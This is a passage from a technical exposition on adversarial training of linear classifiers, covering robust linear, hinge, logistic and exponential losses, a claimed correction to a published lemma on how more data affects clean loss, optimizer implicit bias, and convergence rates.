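The attack therefore has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of variance τ in every feature. At ε = 0, τ is zero and w = Σ⁻¹μ, the classical linear discriminant. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without bound and the direction of w approaches that of μ. The linear loss with a Euclidean limit gives the direction of μ at every budget, but that direction is generally right only just before collapse.

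With the first two features of the example and an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, τ is about 0.015. The best weight on the second feature is then 8.4 times the weight on the first. This ratio is 20 without an attack and 0.56 under the linear loss. The robust error is 0.65% for the best weights and 8.3% for weights in the direction of μ. The best weights point in the direction of μ if and only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that the noise has the same variance in every direction that contributes to μ.

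**Correlated features.** In the earlier example, the two features are y plus noise and the noise alone. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5. With enough data, training with the linear loss under an ℓ∞ attack gives the second feature no weight, and the resulting classifier has a robust error of 8.1% at a budget of 0.3. The weights (1, −1) have zero robust error at the same budget. They cancel the noise, so every example has a clean margin of 1, and the attack reduces it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to 0.4. Training with the linear loss does not produce these weights because their average robust margin is lower than the 0.7 for weights (1, 0).

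**Outliers.** Because u is an average, one extreme example can change it by any amount, even if that example is easy to classify. Suppose yx is (0.5, −0.4) for 99 examples and (0.5, 100) for one, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The outlier raises the second coordinate of u from −0.4 to about 0.6. With each weight capped at 1, the linear loss gives weights of (1, 1), so the other 99 examples have a robust margin of −0.5. The soft threshold also gets all 99 wrong. With the hinge loss, the outlier stops contributing to the loss once its robust margin reaches 1, so the same cap gives weights of about (1, 0.008), which classify all 100 examples correctly under attack.

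A learner can keep the simplicity of the linear loss by replacing the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to outliers, such as the median. In this example, the median of yx for each feature is (0.5, −0.4), and the soft threshold then gives weights proportional to (0.2, −0.1). Under attack, these weights classify the 99 ordinary examples correctly and misclassify only the outlier.

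## How more data changes the linear-loss classifier

Under the linear loss, a training sample affects the classifier only through the label-weighted mean u. Two papers argue that after adversarial training, more data can make the classifier worse on unperturbed inputs, even though it brings u closer to the true mean μ. Both measure the clean linear loss, the average of −y w·x on fresh, unperturbed examples, and calculate it from the same formula for the trained weights.

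That formula is wrong for any feature whose sample mean is smaller than the attack budget. Correcting it halves the effect in the first paper. It also removes the second paper's most surprising result, that more data first helps, then hurts, then helps again.

### Two results about Gaussian classes

Both papers use the two equally likely Gaussian classes described earlier, except that each feature j can have its own standard deviation σⱼ, and no mean μⱼ is negative. The attack is ℓ∞ with budget ε, and no weight can exceed W in absolute value. The trained weights depend on the training sample, so both papers average the clean loss over all possible training samples of size n.

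Chen and colleagues study the gap between two classifiers trained on the same sample, defined as the clean loss after adversarial training minus the clean loss after ordinary training. The usual expectation is that more data closes this gap. They prove that it is never negative, and that its behavior depends on the budget:

- If ε is below every μⱼ, the gap grows at first, then shrinks to zero once the sample is large enough.
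- If ε is above every μⱼ, the gap grows with every added example and tends to 2W Σⱼ μⱼ.

When all features have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ε is below μ, the gap is sure to grow as long as n is below

max(3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ))) × (σ/μ)².

For μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the bound is about 18 examples. It grows without limit as ε approaches μ, so a learner who doesn't know the true mean can't tell in advance when the gap will start to close.

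Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for features that take only two values. Feature j equals yθⱼ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθⱼ otherwise, so τ measures how informative the features are. The gap follows the same overall trends as n grows, but it zigzags because an average of a few two-valued numbers can take only a few values.

The gap can widen because ordinary training improves faster, even if the adversarially trained classifier isn't getting worse. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) make the stronger claim that the adversarially trained classifier can itself get worse. They look at its clean loss alone and describe three regimes.

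| Regime | Budget | Claimed effect of more data on the clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | well below every μⱼ | always lowers it |
| Medium | below every μⱼ but close to them | lowers it, then raises it, then lowers it again |
| Strong | at least as large as every μⱼ | raises it once n is large enough |

The paper calls the middle pattern double descent, a name machine learning researchers more often use for a similar curve in which model size grows instead of sample size. The theorem for the medium regime assumes that μⱼ/σⱼ is the same for every feature. If the features are identical, the stage in which more data hurts gets longer without limit as ε approaches μ. By the paper's formula, this stage first appears when ε is about 70% of μ.

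They attribute this to two opposing effects of a larger sample. It represents the population better, but it also gives the attacker more data to corrupt. They suggest that the second effect temporarily outweighs the first at medium budgets. They included the strong regime mainly for completeness, since attacks in practice are usually smaller than the signal, so most of the paper's practical message comes from the medium regime.

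### The error in the formula

Both papers rely on a lemma from Chen and colleagues, which gives the adversarially trained weights as

w = W sgn(u − ε sgn(u)),

applied to each feature separately. One feature is enough to test it. Let u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1. Then sgn(u) = 1 and u − ε = −0.5, so the formula gives w = −1. Training is supposed to maximize wu − ε|w|, which takes these values:

- −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 at w = −1
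- 0 at w = 0
- 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 at w = 1.

The formula gives the worst weight in the allowed range. It does so whenever |u| is below ε, because it then returns −W sgn(u), which yields the lowest possible value, −W(|u| + ε). The correct solution is the hard threshold derived earlier, which sets the weight to zero in this case and agrees with the published formula when |u| is above ε.

The published formula would be right if the attacker had to commit to one shift in advance. If the attacker moves yx by −ε sgn(u) and can't react to the learner, the shifted data have mean u − ε sgn(u), and the best capped weight against them has the sign of that mean. But a real attacker sees the new weight and shifts the data the other way. Alternating training fails in the experiments of Balcan and colleagues for the same reason, since the learner fits an outdated attack.

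The experiments in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* also conflict with the formula. When the budget is above the mean and there is plenty of data, the formula gives w = −W, but gradient descent kept the weight near zero and mostly positive. The experiments did not cap the weight, but a cap would not have affected a weight that stayed near zero. The paper cites both earlier works but does not mention the conflict.

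The proceedings page for Chen and colleagues' paper shows no erratum, and Min and colleagues kept the three regimes in their 2021 published version. The corrected results below are not in either paper, so each one comes with its derivation.

### The gap is half as large

Without an attack, the linear loss gives feature j the weight W sgn(uⱼ). If |uⱼ| is above ε, adversarial training gives the same weight, and the feature adds nothing to the gap. If |uⱼ| is below ε, the published formula reverses the weight, a change of 2W, while the hard threshold sets it to zero, a change of W. The corrected gap is therefore exactly half the published one in every training sample and on average.

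This argument doesn't depend on the features being Gaussian, so it also covers the two-valued features. Halving a curve changes its height but not where it rises or falls, so everything Chen and colleagues prove about growth and shrinkage still holds. When the budget is above every mean, the gap tends to W Σⱼ μⱼ instead of twice that amount.

The paper's Gaussian figure uses one feature with μ = 1 and σ = 2, a cap of W = 1, budgets ε from 0.2 to 1.0, and sample sizes n up to 20. For ε = 0.9, the corrected gap is 0.034 at n = 1, 0.172 at n = 4 and 0.375 at n = 16. It peaks at 0.389 when n = 24, just beyond the figure's range, and falls to 0.309 by n = 100. For ε = 1.0, the corrected gap keeps rising toward 0.5, instead of the 1 given by the published formula.

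When n is small, even the sign of u is uncertain, so setting the weight to zero does little harm on average. The gap widens as n grows because u falls between 0 and ε more often. In that range, ordinary training gives the weight the right sign and adversarial training sets it to zero. If ε is below μ, u eventually stays above ε and the two classifiers agree.

An adversarially trained classifier can make fewer mistakes on clean data even when the gap is positive. Take the earlier example with μ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), σ = 0.3 and ε = 0.3, and suppose there is unlimited data. Ordinary training gives the weights (W, W, W) and adversarial training gives (W, W, 0), so the gap is 0.1W and the adversarially trained classifier has the higher clean loss. But the third feature adds more noise than signal, so dropping it lowers the clean error from about 0.19% to 0.05%.

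### The double descent disappears

To find the corrected clean loss, start with the average weight on feature j. It is W times the probability that uⱼ > ε, minus W times the probability that uⱼ < −ε. The sample mean uⱼ is normal with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ/√n. Write

xⱼ = √n μⱼ/σⱼ and δⱼ = ε/μⱼ,

for features whose mean isn't zero, and let Φ again be the standard normal distribution function. The two probabilities are then Φ(xⱼ(1 − δⱼ)) and 1 − Φ(xⱼ(1 + δⱼ)). The clean loss of a fixed w is −w·μ, and test examples are independent of the training sample, so the average clean loss is

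−W Σⱼ μⱼ [Φ(xⱼ(1 − δⱼ)) + Φ(xⱼ(1 + δⱼ)) − 1].

If every δⱼ is below 1, the budget is smaller than every mean, and both arguments of Φ grow with n. The clean loss therefore falls with every added example. This condition holds throughout the weak and medium regimes, so the rise in clean loss in the middle of the medium regime came from the wrong formula.

The table gives the clean loss for the single feature in the papers' figures, with μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1.

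| n | Ordinary training | ε = 0.9, published | ε = 0.9, corrected | ε = 1.5, published | ε = 1.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.383 | −0.315 | −0.349 | −0.208 | −0.296 |
| 4 | −0.683 | −0.340 | −0.511 | 0.078 | −0.302 |
| 16 | −0.954 | −0.204 | −0.579 | 0.637 | −0.159 |
| 100 | −1.000 | −0.383 | −0.691 | 0.988 | −0.006 |
| Unlimited | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The published formula doubles the gap between the corrected loss and the loss of ordinary training, so the published loss always equals twice the corrected loss minus the ordinary loss. Between n = 4 and n = 16, the ordinary loss falls by 0.272 and the corrected loss of adversarial training falls by only 0.068. The published curve therefore rises by 0.272 − 2 × 0.068 = 0.136, even though both classifiers improve.

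The explanation about corrupted data does not apply to this model. For a given w, the attack lowers every example's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the average reduction does not depend on the number of examples.

**Budgets above the mean.** More data can still raise the clean loss if ε exceeds μ, but the loss tends to 0, the value for zero weights, and not to +Wμ. It first falls, because a larger sample makes a negative weight less likely. Setting the derivative of the corrected formula to zero shows that it turns upward at

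n = (σ/μ)² × ln((δ + 1)/(δ − 1)) / (2δ).

For ε = 1.5 in the table, this is about 2.1, and the loss reaches its minimum of −0.323 at n = 2. If ε = μ, the corrected loss keeps falling as n grows and tends to −Wμ/2. Min and colleagues include this case in the strong regime, so their claim that the loss eventually rises is wrong there too.

The clean loss can still rise and then fall a second time when ε is above some means and below others, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a second has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.2, and ε = 0.9. With W = 1, the clean loss is −0.526 at n = 1, falls to −0.700 at n = 6, rises to −0.658 at about n = 36, and then falls toward −1. The loss rises because the attacker can cancel the second feature. As the sample grows, training more reliably gives that feature a weight of zero, and the classifier loses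 whatever it contributed on clean data. Meanwhile, the weight on the first feature becomes reliable only slowly, because its mean is barely above ε.

### The loss under attack always improves

Clean loss isn't what adversarial training minimizes. The average linear loss under attack falls with n at every budget. A weight of W on feature j contributes W(ε − μⱼ) to this loss, a weight of −W contributes W(ε + μⱼ), and a zero weight contributes nothing. Using the same two probabilities, the average loss under attack is

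W Σⱼ [(ε − μⱼ) Φ(xⱼ(1 − δⱼ)) + (ε + μⱼ) Φ(−xⱼ(1 + δⱼ))].

The second term is the loss from a weight with the wrong sign, which becomes less likely as n grows. The first term also falls, unless the budget ε equals μⱼ, in which case it is zero. If ε is below μⱼ, a positive weight has negative loss and becomes more likely with more data. If ε is above μⱼ, a positive weight has positive loss and becomes less likely. A feature with mean zero has positive loss whenever its weight isn't zero, and more data makes a nonzero weight less likely.

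| n | Loss under attack, ε = 0.9 | Loss under attack, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.170 |
| 16 | −0.058 | 0.079 |
| 100 | −0.069 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | −0.1 | 0 |

At ε = 1.5, then, lowering the loss under attack raises the clean loss. But with unlimited data, the published formula sets w = −1, which gives a clean loss of 1 and a loss under attack of 2.5, while zero weights would make both 0.

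### Simulations and a theorem that don't need the formula

Min and colleagues also report results that don't depend on the lemma, and in some of them more data raises the clean loss or the clean error. The phenomenon in their title therefore occurs, even though their main theorem does not hold.

One simulation uses a single feature with μ = σ = 1 and a classifier that predicts +1 when x is above a threshold. Training directly minimizes the number of robust errors on the sample. Usually an interval of thresholds ties for the fewest errors, and the simulation breaks ties either at random or by choosing the threshold with the lowest true clean error. Both methods give the same pattern. For budgets up to 0.5, the clean error falls as the sample grows beyond three examples. With more data, it rises and then falls for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, and rises for budgets above 1.

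This classifier differs from the one in the theorem because its direction is fixed and training sets only the intercept. At a budget of 1.5, a threshold of zero gives a clean error of 15.9% but a robust error of 69.1%. Predicting the same label for every input gives an error of 50% with or without the attack. As the sample grows, minimizing robust errors therefore moves the threshold away from zero, so the clean error rises and the robust error falls, both toward 50%.

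At a budget of 0.9, a threshold of zero is the best choice, but its robust error is 46.0%, barely better than that of a constant prediction. This difference is too small to detect reliably in a small sample, so training may select an extreme threshold instead. Extreme thresholds lie farther out in larger samples, which probably explains the temporary rise in clean error in the simulation. Once there is enough data to detect the difference, the clean error falls again.

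**The hinge loss.** Another simulation trains a support vector machine with the robust hinge loss, an intercept and a squared ℓ2 penalty. The two features have unit variance, and the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With more data, the clean hinge loss falls for small budgets and rises for large ones. The change happens somewhere between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. Min and colleagues note that 0.7 is still below the mean of each feature, and suggest that in more complicated models even fairly weak attacks can make extra data harmful.

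As the training set grows, however, the clean error at ε = 0.7 tends to 7.9% and the robust error to 33.6%. Both are the lowest that any classifier can achieve on these data. These limits follow from the symmetry of the distribution, which stays the same if the two features are swapped or if the signs of all inputs and labels are reversed. Since the objective is also convex, the solution with unlimited data has equal weights and no intercept. The weights aren't zero because the budget of 0.7 is below the collapse threshold, which is 1 here.

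The clean hinge loss is higher only because adversarial training makes the weights smaller. At ε = 0.7 with a negligible penalty, the weights approach about (0.64, 0.64), which gives a clean hinge loss of 0.237. Weights of about (1.28, 1.28) make the same predictions and give the lowest possible clean hinge loss, 0.195. In this simulation, the clean hinge loss can therefore rise while the classifier approaches the best possible one.

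Min and colleagues find a similar change of regime in regression when they fit a single coefficient with squared loss. More data starts to hurt at a budget between 0.6 and 0.8 if the input is standard normal, and between 4.0 and 7.0 if it is one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. They suggest that the second distribution is more robust because its values are whole numbers, at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that the second input is larger. Its root mean square is about 6.4, compared with 1 for the first, so the same budget is a much smaller relative change.

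Their other theorem is about the error count and uses a deliberately artificial problem called the Manhattan model. Each of N locations along a line has one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, with μ below 1/4. The classifier is a step function rather than a linear function, so its boundary can have a different height at each location. Training minimizes the number of robust errors and breaks ties by keeping the boundary as close to zero as possible.

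Min and colleagues prove that the clean error is zero for every n if ε < 2μ, and rises with every added example if 2μ < ε ≤ 1/2. At a location with no training data, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both clean points correctly. Once a location has data, training moves the boundary a distance ε − μ from zero toward the less common class there, which protects the more common class. If ε > 2μ, this distance exceeds μ, so the boundary passes the less common class's clean point and misclassifies it.

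Their proof counts both points at such a location as errors, although only one of them is wrong, so its error rate is twice too large. The correct average clean error is

½ × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ),

which still rises with n. With ten locations, it is 5% after one example and about 33% after ten, and it tends to 50%.

The robust error falls as the clean error rises. At a location with no data, the attacker can push both points across the boundary, so both count as robust errors. At a location with data, the protected class is classified correctly under every perturbation smaller than ε, and only the other class is misclassified. The robust error is therefore 100% minus the clean error. It falls from 95% after one example to about 67% after ten. More data raises the clean error here because the learner achieves robustness for one class, the aim of adversarial training, by misclassifying the other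 class at each location with data.

**Robust error in small samples.** None of these results shows that more data raises the robust error. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) measures the robust error directly, for attacks aimed at the part of the input that identifies the class, such as masking part of an image. In its experiments, with the sample size fixed at 20 or 50, the robust error rises as the attack budget used in training increases. Larger budgets make the attack slightly less likely to succeed against correct predictions, but they increase the clean error by more than enough to cancel that benefit.

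Adversarial training does the most harm in small samples, as the paper's theory predicts. With enough data, it gives a lower robust error than ordinary training, even against these attacks. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-10 images with masking.

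## Hinge, logistic and exponential losses on separable data

Unlike the linear loss, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses respond to individual examples, and on separable data the ones nearest the decision boundary can end up deciding the classifier. Let γ be the greatest distance, in the attack norm, that a linear classifier can keep between the boundary and every training example while classifying them all correctly:

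γ = max over ‖w‖* = 1 of minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ.

The sample is robustly separable exactly when the budget ε is below γ. Many weight vectors then make no robust errors on the sample, and the choice among them depends on the loss and the optimizer.

### The hinge loss stops at finite weights

The robust hinge loss is zero when every robust margin is at least 1. On robustly separable data, some finite w achieves this, and so does every longer vector in the same direction. Some vectors in other directions usually do too.

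For a single example with yx = (1, 0.5) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the robust margin is 0.75w₁ + 0.25w₂ when the weights are nonnegative. The weight vectors (1, 1), (4/3, 0) and (0, 4) all have robust margin 1 and therefore zero hinge loss, but they classify many other inputs differently.

A very small penalty on the Euclidean length of w breaks the tie in favor of the shortest vector, which solves

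minimize ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖* ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the robust maximum-margin problem. Its solution has a smallest robust margin of exactly 1, so making w shorter is the same as making that margin larger relative to the length of w. The solution therefore has the same direction as the solution of

maximize minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*) subject to ‖w‖₂ = 1.

In the example, the shortest vector is (1.2, 0.4).

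Without a penalty, gradient descent stops at the first zero-loss vector it reaches, so the result depends on the starting point and the step size. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study the closely related Perceptron, whose loss is max(0, −m). They assume an ℓ2 attack, inputs of length at most 1 and a start at zero. The algorithm updates on one attacked example at a time and stops after at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates.

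Their argument extends to the hinge loss. Each update with step size η raises the component of w along the best direction by at least η(γ − ε), and it raises the squared length of w by at most 2η + η²(1 + ε)². The first quantity can't outgrow the length of w, so updates must stop. When they do, every training example is farther from the boundary than ε by at least

(γ − ε) / (2 + η(1 + ε)²).

The best possible value is γ − ε, so with small steps the hinge loss guarantees almost half of it.

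### The logistic and exponential losses settle on a direction

The logistic and exponential losses are never zero, so on robustly separable data the weights keep growing. If w has length s and the unit vector in its direction has smallest robust margin r over the n examples, the adversarial exponential risk lies between exp(−sr)/n and exp(−sr). When s is large, this risk is close to the lowest possible for that length only if r is close to its maximum. The logistic loss behaves the same way because it is close to exp(−m) at large margins m.

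This compares vectors of equal length, but gradient descent doesn't fix the length. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent has the same limit. Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ − εv, where v is the gradient of the dual norm and the weights are the slopes of the loss. As w grows, the slopes for all but the nearest examples become negligible in comparison. In the limit, w is a nonnegative combination of the nearest examples' vectors alone, which is the optimality condition of the robust maximum-margin problem.

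Under an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training, that of the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the budget ε. The penalty ε‖w‖₂ equals ε for every w of length 1, so the attack lowers the smallest margin of each such classifier by the same amount and doesn't change which one has the largest.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the limit changes with ε because weight vectors of the same Euclidean length can have different sums of absolute weights. In the one-example problem, gradient descent tends to the direction (2, 1) without an attack and (3, 1) when ε = 0.25. From ε = 0.5 up to γ = 1, it tends to (1, 0). Li and colleagues show that, as ε approaches γ, the limit tends to the classifier that keeps the examples as far as possible from the boundary in the attack norm.

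### The optimizer also chooses

The Euclidean length appears in this problem because gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other methods use other measures of step size. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which lowers the loss fastest for a given sum of absolute changes. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, which lowers the loss fastest when the largest change is limited.

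*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for the exponential loss with infinitesimal steps, each method finds the robust separator that is smallest in that method's norm. For the hinge loss, a very small penalty in the same norm selects the same direction. The table applies this to the example yx = (1, 0.5) under ℓ∞ attacks.

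| Optimizer, for the exponential loss | Penalty, for the hinge loss | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The budget doesn't matter for coordinate descent here or for gradient descent under an ℓ2 attack. In both cases, the optimizer's norm is dual to the attack's norm, so ε‖w‖* is the same for every candidate.

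Matching the optimizer to the attack in this way isn't always best on fresh data. For ℓ∞ attacks, Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on the robust error of the minimum-ℓ1-norm and minimum-ℓ2-norm separators. If only a few features matter but every input has many nonzero features, the ℓ1 bound is lower with or without an attack. If many features matter but each input has only a few nonzero ones, the ℓ2 bound is lower, even under attack. If few features matter and each input has few nonzero ones, the bounds are similar without an attack, but the ℓ1 bound becomes lower than the ℓ2 bound as the attack budget grows.

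These are only bounds, but simulations on Gaussian data also show that the choice of optimizer has an effect. Gradient descent and coordinate descent have similar gaps between training and test accuracy without an attack, but under an ℓ∞ attack the gap in robust accuracy is larger for gradient descent. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares, and running gradient descent on the numbers being squared, also reduces the gap. The set of possible classifiers stays the same, so only the path of training changes.

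### How fast training gets there

Charles and colleagues analyze the logistic loss under an ℓ2 attack with ε below γ. With a small enough constant step size, the adversarial risk after t steps is at most about ln²t / ((γ − ε)² t). After a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε), this risk is below ln 2 / n, so the classifier labels every training example correctly even under attack.

Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, can need exponentially many steps to reach the same distance from the boundary. In one example, the only input is (1, 0), labeled +1, and training starts from the poor weights (0, c) with step size 1. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, and the first grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

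The lower bound stated for this example is too high. For c = 5, it implies that ordinary training needs at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) steps to put the input 0.5 from the boundary, but it needs only 19. The correct number for a distance α is roughly exp(cα/√(1 − α²)), which still grows exponentially as α approaches γ = 1. For α = 0.95, it is about 4 million. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.95 reaches this distance in eight steps of the same size, because the attack also pushes the second weight down. Starting from zero would avoid the slow training in this example, since the first ordinary step would already point in the best direction.

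The gradient steps matter too. Charles and colleagues consider a learner that instead picks, in each round, any separator of the original data and all the adversarial examples so far. In the worst case, its separators can stay very close to the original examples for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features.

For the exponential loss, Li and colleagues prove that under an ℓ2 attack, the error in the direction of w shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. The attack reduces the margin per unit length of w from γ to γ − ε, so w must be longer to reach the same loss. When ε is 95% of γ, w must be about 20 times as long. Its component away from the best direction stays bounded, so the extra length reduces the error in direction. But the theorem requires γ − ε to shrink roughly as 1/√T, so the learner needs to know γ almost exactly. It also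 assumes that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole feature space.

For other attack norms, they bound the distance between the unit vector along w and its limit by a term of order 1/√(ln t), and their result can require a step size exponentially small in the square root of the number of features. Feng and Paudice prove a faster rate of ln ln t / ln t for the logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks, without requiring small steps.

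Normalized gradient descent is much faster because it divides each gradient by the current loss. The steps therefore don't shrink as the loss falls, and w grows in proportion to t instead of ln t. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves rates for this method with the exponential loss. In the table, p is the attack norm. The rates omit constants, and those in the second row also omit logarithms.

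| Result | Attack | Quantity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | ℓ2 | adversarial risk | ln²t / t |
| Li and colleagues, budget tuned to t | ℓ2 | error in direction | 1/√t |
| Li and colleagues | general ℓp | distance to limiting direction | 1/√(ln t) |
| Feng and Paudice | ℓ∞ | distance to limiting direction | ln ln t / ln t |
| Wang and colleagues, normalized steps | 1 < p ≤ 2 | shortfall in smallest robust margin | 1/t |
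| Wang and colleagues, with acceleration | 1 < p ≤ 2 | shortfall in smallest robust margin | 1/t² |
| Wang and colleagues, with acceleration | finite p > 2 | shortfall in smallest robust margin | 1/t |

These rates hide constants that depend on the data, and under ℓ∞ attacks the constants can be very large. For any budget ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε. This holds for every constant step size. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, a step size proportional to T can reduce the loss to roughly 1/T².

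The dataset has one example, which has one strong feature and 16T⁴ features that are weaker than the attack. The weights on the weak features should be zero, but they oscillate around zero and together keep the loss high. If training continues forever, the loss increases at infinitely many steps. Practitioners are unlikely to meet this worst case. With ε = 1, the smallest dataset the theorem covers has about 286 million features.

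### A two-point example and early stopping

Feng and Paudice show that the rate of ln ln t / ln t can't be improved in general, using two examples with label +1, x₁ = (0.5, 0.25) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.5), and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. When both weights are positive, the attack moves the examples to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), so the robust margins are

- w₁/4 for the first example
- (w₁ + w₂)/4 for the second.

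The limiting direction is (1, 0). A positive w₂ doesn't help the first example, which has the smaller margin, and a negative w₂ would hurt both.

Gradient descent approaches this direction slowly because the second example keeps increasing w₂. Both examples increase w₁, which grows like 4 ln t, so the slope of the loss on the second example is roughly proportional to exp(−w₂/4)/t. Each step therefore increases exp(w₂/4) by an amount proportional to 1/t. These increases add up to a multiple of ln t, so w₂ grows without bound, like 4 ln ln t, but w₂/w₁ tends to zero.

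After a million steps of size 1, starting from zero, the distance from the limiting direction is about 0.20, compared with about 0.19 for ln ln t / ln t. The ratio w₂/w₁ falls from 0.75 after the first step to about 0.33 after a thousand steps and 0.21 after a million. Getting within 0.1 of the limit takes more than 10¹⁵ steps. Normalized steps with the exponential loss get that close in fewer than 600 in this example, although the theorems of Wang and colleagues don't cover ℓ∞ attacks.

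A learner who stops ordinary gradient descent therefore doesn't get the robust maximum-margin classifier, and can't tell this from the training error. In the example, the classifier labels both points correctly under attack after one step, but its direction is still changing a million steps later.

The same thing happens on larger samples. After t steps, the smallest robust margin is roughly ln t. An example whose robust margin is 10% larger has a slope t^(−0.1) times that of the smallest-margin example, and this ratio is still about 0.25 after a million steps. The stopped classifier therefore depends on many more examples than the limiting one. The number of steps acts much like a limit on the length of w, so it is worth tuning on held-out data in the same way.

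How much the difference matters depends on the measure. After a million steps in the two-point example, with the weight vector scaled to unit length, the smallest robust margin is only about 2% below its maximum. But the sum of absolute weights is 18% larger than in the limit, so an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin of a new example by 18% more.

Training longer isn't always better. For spherical Gaussian classes, the best classifier under an ℓ∞ attack soft-thresholds the mean, and training with small steps starts close to this classifier. The robust maximum-margin direction instead depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, which can be unusual.

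### Budgets above the separable limit

If ε exceeds γ, every w leaves some example with a negative robust margin, and making w longer eventually raises the loss, so the logistic and exponential losses have finite minimizers. Li and colleagues prove this for the exponential loss and show that the minimizer also minimizes the clean risk plus a penalty λ‖w‖*. Since the adversarial exponential risk is the clean risk times exp(ε‖w‖*), setting its gradient to zero gives λ = ε × (clean risk at the solution). They describe the minimizer as unique, but it need not be. If two features are identical, for example, the learner can split a weight between them without changing the loss under an ℓ∞ attack.

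Once ε reaches ‖u‖, where u is the mean of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, training gives w = 0, as before. By duality, γ is the smallest norm of any weighted average of these vectors, and u is one such average, so γ ≤ ‖u‖. When ε is between γ and ‖u‖, the loss determines how much each example counts, so different losses can give different directions for w.

Suppose yx takes the following values in a sample of 12 examples:

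- (2, 1) for eight examples
- (1, 2) for two
- (0, 1) for one
- (1, 0) for one.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, γ is 0.5 because the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5). For every budget below 0.5, gradient descent with the logistic or exponential loss tends to the direction (1, 1). The hinge loss with a tiny Euclidean penalty also gives this direction for these budgets.

At a budget of 1, the attack turns the four vectors into (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so each weight can be optimized separately. Raising w₁ increases the margin on eight examples and decreases it on one. Raising w₂ increases the margin on two examples and decreases it on one.

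| Loss | Weights at ε = 1 | Ratio w₁ : w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a Euclidean limit | proportional to (7, 1) | 7 : 1 |
| Logistic | (ln 8, ln 2), about (2.08, 0.69) | 3 : 1 |
| Exponential | half the logistic weights | 3 : 1 |
| Hinge | (1, 1) | 1 : 1 |

All four classifiers classify 10 of the 12 examples correctly under attack, so they have the same robust training error. Once the majority's robust margin reaches 1, the size of the majority no longer affects the hinge loss. The logistic and exponential losses happen to give the same direction here because the data are symmetric.

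### Fitting wrong labels in high dimensions

With enough features, even a sample with some wrong labels can be robustly separable. The logistic and exponential losses then lead to a classifier that fits every wrong label. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen and colleagues prove that such a classifier can still have nearly the lowest possible robust error.

They consider two equally likely classes with means ±μ and independent noise in each feature, with tails no heavier than Gaussian. At most a fraction ν of the labels are wrong. Training uses gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero with small steps. The theorem has four main conditions:

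- The number of features d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖₂² and n² ln n.
- ‖μ‖₂² is at least a large constant times both ln n and ε‖μ‖*.
- The budget is below γ and below a constant.
- ν is below a small constant.

For an ℓp attack with p ≤ 2, the robust error after unlimited training is then, with high probability, at most

ν + exp(−C(S − ε)²), where S = (‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖*) / ((C′ + ε)√d),

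and C and C′ are constants. The bound is useful only if S is well above ε. If n is fixed and ‖μ‖₂ grows like d^r with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2, it tends to ν. For finite p above 2, the ε in S − ε becomes ε × d^(1/q − 1/2), with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the budget may have to shrink as features are added.

A rough calculation shows why fitting the wrong labels does so little harm. Suppose there are 50 training examples, five of them mislabeled, and 100,000 features, each with a mean of 0.1y and unit noise, so that ‖μ‖₂ is about 32. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about 100,000 and is nearly perpendicular to the others. Adding a small multiple of a mislabeled example to w can therefore make w fit that example's wrong label with little effect on its predictions for other examples.

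Under an ℓ2 attack, the limit is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. It gives each mislabeled example only about 1.7 times the weight of a correctly labeled one, so the wrong labels don't dominate under the exponential loss. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the largest loss on any training example stays within a constant factor of the smallest.

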